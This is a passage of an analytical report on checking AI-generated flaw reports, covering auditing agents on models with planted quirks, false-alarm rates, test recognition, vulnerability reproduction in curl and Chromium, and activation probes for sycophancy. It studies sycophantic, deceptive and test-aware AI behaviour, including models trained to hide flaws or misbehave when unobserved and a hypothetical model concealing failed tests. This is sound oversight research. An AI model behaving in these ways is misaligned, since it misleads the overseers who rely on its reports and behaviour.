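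In the three best conditions, a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the target's responses. When the investigator had to write such inputs itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

Extra evidence could also mislead the investigator. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, and in half of the runs where the investigator read Petri's summaries, it tested ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation. Investigators with ordinary conversation almost never raised self-preservation. With the summaries, the investigator identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its success with the animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 runs to 37. A summary can thus bias a reporter even if it contains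 no opinion of the target.

### Telling the investigator that a flaw exists

Sheshadri and colleagues tell the investigator in its instructions that they have planted a misaligned behaviour in the target. They ask it to finish with close to the maximum number of distinct, plausible candidates, if the evidence supports that many. Throughout the audit, they send it an automatic message repeating that "there IS a specific quirk that has been intentionally inserted" and asking it to keep searching even if it is certain it has found the behaviour. They also tell the models that write inputs for the three best tools that a flaw exists.

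Some of the other instructions are good practice. The investigator has to quote the target, change one feature of a request at a time, and state its remaining uncertainty. But it cannot complete the task by reporting that the target is sound, and it is not penalized for a long list of reported flaws if one entry is right.

A success under these instructions shows that the investigator could name the planted behaviour within ten guesses when it knew there was one to find, but not whether it would also report flaws in a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the unaltered Llama displays each behaviour, but they report no runs in which the investigator audited it. The 35.5% is therefore a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires both.

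The missing comparison matters most for common faults. An investigator with ten guesses might write "flatters the user" about almost any chat assistant, and it would score a hit on every model with planted flattery. Flattery was among the behaviours that investigators reliably identified through ordinary conversation. They may well have observed it, but the success rate doesn't show whether they did or only guessed well. Testers could check by running the investigator on the unaltered Llama and counting how often it names each of the 14 behaviours. They could also count how often it reports flattery in the 52 of the collection's 56 models that have no planted flattery.

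The comparison between tools, which was the study's main purpose, is more reliable. Every condition used the same basic instructions and the same limit of ten predictions, so an assurance that a flaw exists can't by itself explain the rise from 35.5% to 58.0%. It would be a mistake, though, to use the same instructions on a new model and treat the results as findings. If the safety team gave A these instructions and had it examine B, the team could expect up to ten flaw reports with supporting quotations, whether or not B had a flaw.

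### Admissions from models with nothing to admit

An auditor can also presuppose the fault when questioning the target. Kane and colleagues tried this on their five flawed models and the five twins. For example, they asked a model why it sometimes gives up before the end of a long list, and had it continue a reply that began "Honestly, the real reason I truncate multi-item tasks is". In other attempts, the model continued a bug report or a researcher's note about an assistant with the same fault.

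For each behaviour, the researchers used five supplied openings and five such documents, and collected 100 continuations of each from both models. An AI judge counted a continuation as an admission if it acknowledged the pattern, described it clearly, or gave a plausible cause for it. The judge found admissions at indistinguishable rates in the flawed models and their twins. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so an admission was no evidence of the flaw, even when it came from a model that had it. An auditor who had no twins to compare against could easily have mistaken these admissions for real confessions.

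The questions already contained the accusation, so any fluent continuation could count as an admission. Anthropic's auditors had used a less leading version of this technique. They began the model's reply with a supposedly private note about what it should remember not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. The opening implied that there was a secret but didn't say what it was, so the auditors hadn't supplied the answer. An ordinary model might still invent a secret, so auditors would need to try the same opening on a clean copy to learn how often it also mentioned reward models. In AuditBench, models that researchers had pushed towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they weren't guilty of, which sent investigators after false leads.

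A can sincerely report a confession from B that is worthless as evidence. If A asks why B conceals failed tests, B may offer a reason only because the question assumes that it does, and A may believe that B has confessed. The safety team should therefore check what A asked B and put the same questions to a clean model.

The flawed models did differ from their twins in how they responded to further training. Kane and colleagues trained each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small, randomly chosen share of its parameters, the numbers that determine what a model does. If too few parameters can change, no model learns the behaviour, and if too many can, every model does. In between, a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it more readily. When 5% of the parameters could change, every flawed model came to show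 its behaviour more strongly than its twin.

The researchers also compared the flawed models with each other by training each on examples of all five behaviours. Training 5% of the parameters taught four of the five models their own behaviour about as fully as training every parameter, but this wasn't true of the other behaviours. The exception was the model that leaves lists unfinished. This second control helps rule out the possibility that the flawed models learn any bad behaviour faster.

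Such a test would let the safety team check A's accusation without relying on what A or B says. It needs access to B's weights, examples of the suspected behaviour, and a comparison model. It doesn't reveal when B misbehaves. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it raises false alarms or misses real flaws, nor have they compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Naming the right flaw

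A reporter can correctly say that a target is flawed but misidentify the flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on AI-assisted checking tests whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution. Much less of it tests whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found what is wrong with it. They argue that without that information, there is less reason to expect the method to work on new problems.

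The five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Each has long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. The errors are serious enough to produce a wrong conclusion, so a critic could reject a solution just because it reached a different answer itself. It could also reject one because the writing seems careless. A critic that did either would score well on verdicts but fail on problems it can't solve itself, where an overseer most needs help.

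The same distinction changes what a report about a model is worth. Suppose A examines 100 copies that conceal failed tests and 100 clean copies, with these invented results:

| What A reports | Flawed copies | Clean copies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some hidden defect | 90 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Concealment of failed tests | 30 | 3 | 10 |

A's general claim that a model has a hidden defect is almost useless as evidence, but its specific claim of concealment is useful. A test that recorded only whether A found "a flaw" would give it a hit rate of 90%, even though A usually named the wrong one. The remaining reports on clean copies may be true, because a copy without the planted flaw may have others, so the testers should look into those reports separately.

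Investigators can have the right evidence and still misidentify the flaw. One behaviour planted in AuditBench makes a model drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this rising enthusiasm directly, but investigators misread it as sycophancy, so developers who acted on their report would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

### How many clean copies a test needs

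A reporter that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some later. If its true false-alarm rate is F, the chance that it raises none on n independent clean copies is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

With 60 clean copies and no false alarms, the bound is 4.9%. One false alarm would raise it to about 7.7%.

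The table shows why this matters for rare flaws. It assumes a 90% hit rate, a flaw in one out of 100 targets, and the highest false-alarm rate the bound allows.

| Clean copies, no false alarms | Upper bound on false-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 24% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 48% |

Even if the reporter makes no false accusations on 300 clean copies, the team can't rule out that about half of its accusations in real audits are false. The reporter may be much more accurate than that, but the test is too small to show it. If half of all targets had the flaw, a perfect record on 60 clean copies would be enough to show that a reported flaw is at least 95% likely to be real.

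The clean copies have to be separate models, because 60 audits of one model show only how often the reporter accuses that model, which may be unusually easy to clear. Sixty copies made with the same recipe are better, but they still share any effects of that recipe. Small models are fairly quick to train. The clean twins that Kane and colleagues trained took about two hours each on a single graphics processor, so 60 would take about 125 hours. For a model the size of those that companies release, a team may be able to train only a few copies and would have to rely partly on results from smaller models.

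### Planted flaws and natural ones

The main objection to this kind of test is that planted flaws may differ from those that arise by accident, and may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw might be more diffuse. In Anthropic's audit, a simple search of the training data for text about AI models with worrying behaviour turned up the crucial documents, but there may be no such documents when a flaw arises naturally.

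Planted flaws can also be harder to detect than natural ones, because testers train their models to deny the flaw, while a model with an accidental bad habit may not hide it. The success rate on natural flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on planted ones.

A model may lack the flaw that was supposedly planted in it. Before using models from AuditBench, Kane and colleagues checked 13 of the smaller versions, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable requests, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen did. Seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, to defer to them and to favour Russia. A reporter that found no flattery in the failed flattery model might have been right, but a test scored by the label would have counted a miss. The larger Llama models in the main study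 all showed their behaviours more than the unaltered model did.

One reply to the objection is to plant the same flaw in several ways and check whether the results hold. In AuditBench, the success rate depended on how the flaw was planted. Averaged over tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and then from examples of evasive replies. They succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and whose training also penalised confessions. In that group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Testers who had built only the easiest group would have greatly overestimated their tools. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a natural flaw, so a cautious overseer should use the lower figure.

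Testers can also try a method on natural flaws that someone else has found independently. Other researchers had run an automated search for strange behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and found prompts that made it claim to have run code it hadn't. About a million attempts to make it lash out angrily at the user failed, as did about 920,000 attempts to make it recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues tested their method against these results. When they let training change 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for fabricated code runs and 0% for the other two behaviours.

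Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress after repeated failures, showed a similar gap. When training could change only 5% of its parameters, it reached 89% of its fully trained score for distress and 0% for two arbitrary habits, answering in Greek and mentioning birds. This comparison is less clean because Gemma scored 15 out of 100 for distress before the training and zero for the other two. Subtracting that baseline lowers the 89% to about 83%, so most of the difference remains. Two models are too few to show that results on planted flaws generalize, but they are better evidence than more planted flaws would be.

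The AuditBench researchers found a natural flaw when they had an AI model scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the target had continued past its own reply and made up the user's next message. This happened because, on average, 11% of the examples in the affected training sets mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. The scan also flagged other behaviours, but the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further samples.

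An investigator following the published instructions might have dismissed this flaw, because the instructions exclude garbled text and formatting artefacts. Those exclusions make planted behaviours easier to score, but a reporter that learns to look only for the kinds of flaws testers plant may overlook flaws the testers cause by accident. The testers should at least have someone read the reports that don't match the answer key.

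### When the reporter recognises a test

A reporter may behave differently if it realises that it is taking a test. Suppose A recognises 60% of the planted cases as tests and reports the flaw in 95% of those, but reports it in only 45% of the cases it takes for real work. The measured hit rate is

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 45% = 75%

If A never mistakes real audits for tests, its hit rate in them is 45%. The gap could come from A trying to look honest in tests, but also from A looking harder when it expects someone to check its answer. Recognizing a test can also increase false alarms, because a reporter with good reason to expect a planted flaw may accept weaker evidence of one.

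Tests can be misleading when a model's behaviour depends on being watched. Kane and colleagues built flawed models that misbehaved when their instructions said nobody would review the replies, and otherwise behaved well. An auditor who never used such an instruction could have questioned them at length without seeing the flaw. These models were targets trained to behave this way, so they don't show that reporters do so on their own, but a reporter could have the same habit.

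Neither AuditBench nor Anthropic's hidden-objective audit measures how often an AI reporter recognises a test. Anthropic's auditors were people who knew they were taking part in an exercise, and AuditBench's instructions tell its AI investigator that it is playing an auditing game and that the target's maker is fictional. AuditBench's success rates therefore apply to a reporter that knows it is in a test. They could be higher or lower for one that believed it was examining a model a company was about to release.

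The usual response is to make tests look like ordinary work. The safety team could mix flawed and clean copies in with the models that A already examines, using the same requests, file names and amount of material as in real audits. To check the disguise, it could show A a mixture of past tests and real audits in separate conversations and ask which are which. If A does no better than chance, the measured rates are more likely to hold in real work. If A can tell them apart, the team should look for what gives the tests away and report the hit rate separately for the tests that A took to be real audits.

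That check relies on A's answers about what it has noticed. If A had an aim of its own, it could recognise every test and claim to be guessing, so the team might also look for signs of recognition in its reasoning or activations. The disguise doesn't have to be perfect, though, because if A can't rule out that a real audit is a test, any reason to be honest in tests also applies to its real work. This works only if planted cases are common and varied enough for A to take that possibility seriously.

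## Reproducing the reported flaw

A reporter's record on planted flaws gives the overseer a general idea of how far to trust it. For a particular report, the overseer can sometimes do better by reproducing the flaw. Suppose a reporter claims that a certain file crashes a program. If a colleague opens the file on another computer and the program crashes, it hardly matters whether the reporter was careful or just eager to find something. The likelihood ratio now depends on how often a sound program would crash on that file, which should be almost never, rather than on how often this reporter accuses sound targets.

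The reporter's motives still affect which flaws it leaves out and how serious it makes the others sound. The reporter could also fake the demonstration, so someone else has to run it.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how running code changed the company's search for flaws in Firefox. In early trials, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code without running it and raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla's newer system lets the model write and run test cases, so the model can discard suspected flaws that it can't reproduce.

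### From a claim to a repair

A cookie bug in curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, shows how the checks work together. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's software and gets back on later visits. A site at example.co.uk may set cookies for itself but not for all of co.uk, because other sites ending in co.uk would then receive them too. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains that a dot at the end of the address let a site bypass this rule.

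The claim has to be precise enough that a test could prove it false. A test could disprove "curl stores a cookie for all of co.uk if the addresses end in a dot", but "curl's cookie handling looks fragile" is too vague to test. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives similar advice to AI agents that look for bugs. Its *Security for Agents* requires every security report to state the harm an attacker can cause and the steps that cause it.

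The reporter then supplies an input that triggers the flaw, which security researchers call a proof of concept. In the curl case, this is an address ending in a dot and a server that tries to set the forbidden cookie. The Chromium project asks for an effect that anyone can observe from outside. For a memory error, this is usually a crash detected by AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't. For a leak between websites, one site has to obtain text that only a user logged in to the other could see. The project ignores log messages because a reporter can make a demonstration print anything.

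Someone else now runs the input on a fresh copy of the target. Chromium's *Security Shepherd*, a guide for the staff who sort incoming reports, puts the burden of proof on the reporter and lists several kinds of evidence that aren't enough. A crash in a modified browser isn't enough, because a reporter that can alter the program can make it do almost anything. The guide does allow changes to the part that displays web pages, since an attacker may have taken control of it. Staff try to reproduce only bugs of medium severity or above, preferably with an automated system.

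A comparison run repeats the steps without the condition that the reporter says causes the flaw. When Stenberg's example address had no trailing dot, curl correctly refused the cookie. This shows that the dot was responsible and that the test doesn't always find a flaw. A version of the program from before the flaw appeared can also serve as the comparison. Stenberg asks reporters to find the earliest version in which they can trigger the problem.

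Finally, someone repairs the suspected cause and runs the input again. If the flaw has gone, the diagnosis was probably right. Jin and Chen's filter for rejected programs uses the same idea. Stenberg asks reporters to propose a patch, and curl's developers can turn the triggering input into a permanent test. The repaired program must still do its job, though, because disabling cookies altogether would also have stopped this demonstration.

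### Why Chromium distrusts written explanations

A report can describe dangerous code accurately and still be wrong about whether an attacker can reach it. For example, a function might corrupt memory when it receives a very large number, but nobody can trigger the fault if all the code that calls the function checks the number first. To establish that from the code alone, a model has to follow every route to the function. If it skips some, it can still write a convincing account of the attack.

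Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports* tells staff never to accept an AI report's claim that an attacker can reach a flaw unless the report includes a proof of concept or an AddressSanitizer trace, the list of function calls that led to the crash. They should skip the prose and go to the code. An AI can also invent a trace, so staff compare it with the source code to see whether those functions exist and could have called each other in that order. The guide's other warning signs include demonstrations that contain no code and long explanations of a possible bug that give no example of it in Chromium.

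Under this policy, the staff will reject some reports of real flaws. They handle hundreds of reports a week and are told to close a report when in doubt and let the reporter file again with better evidence. They use a strict criterion because each false report takes time from a true one. A team auditing a single model before release might reasonably be more lenient.

Jarom Brown, a security engineer at the code-hosting company GitHub, welcomes AI-assisted findings if the researcher has reproduced them and supplies a working proof of concept, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*. In the same article, Cloudflare's security chief says that AI tools tend to give users the findings they ask for. Anthropic also requires a working proof of concept from people who report flaws in its systems, and it reserves the right to close theoretical reports written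 by AI.

Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared from curl since spring 2026, whereas Chromium's guide describes AI reports as often nonsense. AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months. These reports are typically accurate, though much too long, and tend to include good demonstrations, which used to be the hardest part of a reporter's work. The remaining difficulty is deciding whether an accurate report describes a vulnerability.

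### The scans of curl

In May 2026 curl's maintainers received the results of a scan by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of investigation, the curl team accepted one, at low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

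According to a methodology note in the results, the AI system re-verified each candidate by inspecting the source code again, so "confirmed" meant that it had checked its own work. That can catch a misread line, but a second reading by the same model may repeat the first one's mistake. Running the code might not have removed the three false positives either, because the behaviour was presumably real and the error was treating a documented limitation as a flaw.

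Anthropic later began a service called OSS-Scanner, which looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that sign up. On 5 November 2026 it sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to curl, rating one as medium severity and the rest as low. Each came with a reproducer, and many with a proposed patch. The table gives the maintainers' initial verdicts, as reported in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, beside those from May.

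| Maintainers' verdict | May scan | November scan |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

All five vulnerabilities accepted in November were low severity, including the one the scanner had rated medium. The scanner found something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but called bugs vulnerabilities far too often. Many described situations that no user had ever run into.

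The completely wrong report recommended replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one, which would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A team that checked only whether the patch changed the program's behaviour could have mistaken it for a fix, so the overseer also needs to establish which behaviour is correct.

The scanner also finds serious problems. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to report one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. A malicious server could make curl use memory that it had already released and, in the right conditions, run the attacker's code. The report included a complete software environment for reproducing the attack. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high, and moved the next release two weeks earlier.

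### What the 94.2% measures

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities that its models report in open-source software. It has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce findings, judge whether they are real and rate their severity. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
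| Confirmed as valid by the firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have been patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but those were only 17% of all candidates. The share of all candidates that are valid could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 31,590 are valid, to 99%, if all of them are. Narrowing that range requires some knowledge of how Anthropic chose the 6,376.

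Anthropic says that it prioritises critical and high-severity findings, and that a shortage of human reviewers limits how many it can process. It doesn't describe the reviewed findings as a random sample. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Echo, a software security company, urged caution about the May figures. Echo warned that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so their high rate might only show how good the best candidates were.

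Caution is also needed because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any sorting. Unlike a crash, a hypothesis may never have been demonstrated. If reviewers received a larger share of the crashes than of the hypotheses, the remaining candidates would probably be less reliable, but the dashboard doesn't give the proportions of each.

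In a May update, Anthropic made a more limited extrapolation. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that Mythos rated critical or high, and they confirmed 62.4% of those they assessed as critical or high. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This is safer than applying the rate to every candidate, because the model had at least given the reviewed and unreviewed findings similar ratings. It still assumes that the reviewed findings were no more convincing than the rest.

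Reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed candidates would settle much of this. If a firm reviewed 300 and confirmed half, the confirmation rate for the whole unreviewed group would probably be within six percentage points of 50%. The firms have already done twenty times that many reviews.

### Valid, severe and accepted

The dashboard's true positives include bugs that someone else had already reported, and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because the project doesn't try to defend against that kind of attack. Anthropic says it counts them because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers see the reports. The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how often the models describe something real, but not of how many new vulnerabilities need fixing.

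Reproducing a flaw doesn't necessarily settle how severe it is, because severity depends on facts that may not be in the code, such as who can reach it and what permissions they already have. Help Net Security gives the example of a flaw in MinIO, a data-storage program. Mythos rated it critical and an outside firm rated it high, but MinIO's developers settled on medium because an attacker would need a powerful secret key beforehand and could then only read data.

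On the dashboard, Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. They agreed less on critical ratings. The firms upheld 170 of Claude's 302 and lowered most of the others to high. Of the findings Claude rated critical or high, the firms also rated 96% critical or high. The figure in May was 62.4%, but the two percentages cover different groups of findings. The later one includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Because Anthropic prioritizes serious findings, many that the firms downgraded are probably excluded.

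In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) that it will generally defer to the maintainer in such disagreements. That is sensible where the maintainer knows how people use the software, though an overloaded volunteer also has a reason to prefer a low rating.

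Garrity also doubts the true-positive rate because Anthropic had marked more findings as withdrawn or duplicate (247) than as fixed (202). This is weak evidence of false reports, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the issue was already known or when it edits the details, and a fix can take months. The duplicates are a reason for caution about these totals, though. In November Anthropic lowered three of its counts after discovering that many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings.

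### Why curl accepted so few

curl's maintainers accepted 11% of the November claims as vulnerabilities, while the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Most of this gap comes from the different standards. If curl's ordinary bugs counted as valid, the November rate would be 41 out of 45, or 91%. The firms might not have accepted all 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, so the fair comparison is probably somewhat lower. The May scan would reach only 40% on the same count, but five claims are too few to say much.

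The findings also differed in severity. The scanner had rated 44 of its 45 claims low, close to the line between a vulnerability and a bug, whereas the firms mostly reviewed findings with higher ratings. curl had also recently become stricter about that line, and now dismisses unlikely problems that it would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. Of the scanner's claims, 80% turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. The stricter rule and the scanner may each account for part of that difference.

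Another explanation is that curl has fewer flaws left to find. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* notes that many in the industry drew this conclusion from the May scan, while Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding months. If flaws were rarer, a larger share of claims would also be false. But by November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, some of them presumably in the code that Mythos scanned in May. The scan therefore probably missed real flaws, and reproducing the five it reported could not have shown this.

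A scanner may also not know what a project considers a vulnerability. In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Many of its projects had first written a threat model, a description of what the software should protect against and what it deliberately trusts. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), this let maintainers exclude findings outside the model and made scans about a fifth cheaper. The foundation reports few false positives but gives no rate, so its experience supports the explanation but doesn't show how large the effect is. Better use of curl's documentation might have prevented the three false positives in May.

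### Flaws in a model's behaviour

Chromium's guidance doesn't help with most flaws in AI models. Under that guidance, it isn't a security bug if a crafted prompt makes the browser's AI features produce harmful or misleading output. That is reasonable for a browser project, but misleading output may be the whole problem for the safety team examining model B.

A report from A that B conceals failed tests is harder to check than a report of a crash, for two reasons. B may answer honestly on one run and dishonestly on the next, so a single transcript shows only that the behaviour can occur. Someone also has to judge whether a reply conceals a failure or just leaves out a detail. The team can still use the same sequence of checks if it measures how often B conceals failures over many runs and judges each reply against a written standard.

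In this invented example, A claims that B is more likely to conceal failed tests when the user mentions a deadline. The team asks A to write 40 prompts that it predicts will make B conceal a failure. A colleague copies each prompt and removes only the deadline. The colleague also rejects any prompt that asks for a false answer, such as "tell my manager that everything passed", because many models might comply.

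The team fixes the prompts, the predictions and the judging standard before anyone runs the prompts. Anthropic similarly publishes a hash of each software flaw it finds, a short code that hides the details but would no longer match if anyone changed them. A second colleague, who doesn't know A's predictions, runs all 80 prompts in random order, each in a new conversation. Two judges see the actual test results and B's replies, with any mention of a deadline covered up, but not the prompts.

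| Result for each pair of prompts | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| B conceals the failure only with the deadline | 22 |
| B conceals it only without the deadline | 2 |
| B conceals it both times | 4 |
| B conceals it neither time | 12 |

B concealed the failure in 26 of the 40 conversations with a deadline (65%) and in 6 of the 40 without one (15%). The outcomes differed in 24 pairs, and in 22 of these B concealed the failure only in the conversation with the deadline. If the deadline made no difference, either outcome would be equally likely in each of the 24 pairs, and the chance of at least 22 matching A's report would be about 1 in 56,000. The team can accept that mentioning a deadline makes B conceal more failures on prompts like these, whatever led A to say so.

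The team can't conclude that B conceals 65% of failures in ordinary use, because A chose prompts that it expected to elicit concealment. The 15% rate without a deadline also needs attention, because B seems to conceal some failures that A's explanation doesn't cover. To find out whether the problem is specific to B, the team should run the same prompts on another model that it has reason to believe is honest. If that model does the same, the judges may be too strict, or the prompts may not leave room for a full answer.

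Suppose B had instead concealed 9 failures with a deadline and 8 without. The results would not have supported A's claim about deadlines, but B would still have concealed about a fifth of the failures. The team should record the two findings separately, because a report can describe a real behaviour but give the wrong cause.

An eager reporter could still get a false claim accepted by proposing many. If A proposed 20 explanations that were all wrong, and the team accepted any result with less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, there would be a 64% chance of accepting at least one. The team can guard against this by testing the successful explanation again on new prompts.

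A repair is harder to test in a model than in a program, because retraining can change many behaviours at once. The AuditBench researchers were able to test one by correcting the training data that had made their models invent user messages. If the safety team retrained B to disclose failures, it would need to test B on new prompts, with and without deadlines, to make sure that B hadn't just learned to recognise the old ones. It would also need to check that B doesn't report failures when the tests have passed.

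### Flaws that nobody can reproduce

Some behaviours are too rare to find this way. If B conceals a failure once in 10,000 conversations, the team would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and far more to compare two kinds of prompt. A reporter that knows the trigger can make the search much shorter. If the reporter has seen only one odd transcript, its report may be true even though every attempt to reproduce the behaviour fails.

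Deliberately creating unusual conditions exposes a rare flaw but doesn't show how often it will occur in practice. Exploiting the serious curl vulnerability from September required an upload of about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server, a particular arrangement of memory, and an attacker who knew the victim's type of computer. Stenberg thinks a real attempt would most likely just crash the program. The demonstration proved the attack was possible, but people who knew how curl runs elsewhere had to estimate its likelihood.

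Other reports concern conditions that don't exist yet. A might argue from B's training that B will hide failures once it has the authority to approve its own work. The team can't observe this without giving B that authority or simulating it, and B may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. Rejecting the report for lack of a demonstration would be unreasonable, since the warning is meant to prevent the situation that would provide one. The team can ask A for an earlier sign that the team could test now, such as how B behaves when it approves small, reversible changes. If A can't suggest one, the team can judge the report only by A's record and the strength of its argument.

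A demonstration also doesn't show whether a flaw matters. Chromium doesn't count missing layers of protection as security bugs, which keeps the queue manageable, but an auditor might rightly worry about a system that depends on a single safeguard even if nothing has gone wrong. A sycophantic reporter can exaggerate the importance of a real flaw without saying anything a test could refute. Chromium limits this by having its own staff judge severity from the consequences of an attack, and by telling AI agents to leave severity scores out of their reports. The safety team could similarly write down what would delay B's release before reading A's findings, and remove words such as "critical" from the findings before anyone rates them.

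## Signs of agreement in a model's reasoning and activations

When nobody can reproduce a flaw that model A reports in model B, the overseer might still learn something from how A arrived at the report. Genuine and sycophantic reports that B conceals failed tests may read the same, but the processes that produced them may differ. The overseer can look for that difference in A's activations while it answers, or in the reasoning it writes beforehand.

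### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. The model uses the latest token's final list to choose the next token.

To find out whether activations carry information about a behaviour, researchers collect examples with and without it. The simplest method is to average the activations in each group and subtract:

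direction = average with the behaviour − average without it

To score a new reply, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A high score means the activations resemble those from examples with the behaviour. The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

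A detector may pick up something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Researchers can check this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. If adding the direction makes the behaviour more common, or subtracting it makes the behaviour less common, the direction affects what the model does. Dong and colleagues used steering to shift a model's criterion.

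### Agreeing with true and false claims

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions in a model's activations for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise. For example, a user says "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. Agreement counts as sycophantic if the user's claim is false and genuine if it is true. To rule out ignorance as the reason for agreeing with a false claim, the researchers kept only questions the model could answer when nobody had stated an opinion. It had to be right in at least 80% of 50 tries and assign the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other. They also added compliments such as "You are brilliant" to some replies. The user was a professor, so praise for simple subtraction would be undeserved.

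In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The early layers apparently represent only that the reply agrees with the user. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, and between layers 20 and 30 the detectors distinguished the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both agreement directions in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

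The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour, in percentage points, with the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
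| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Steering one behaviour therefore changed the others little, though it worked well only in some layers. The effects were much weaker on questions about popular misconceptions, where the researchers didn't check what the model knew. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this only to 45.3% and hardly changed genuine agreement.

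### Labels based on truth

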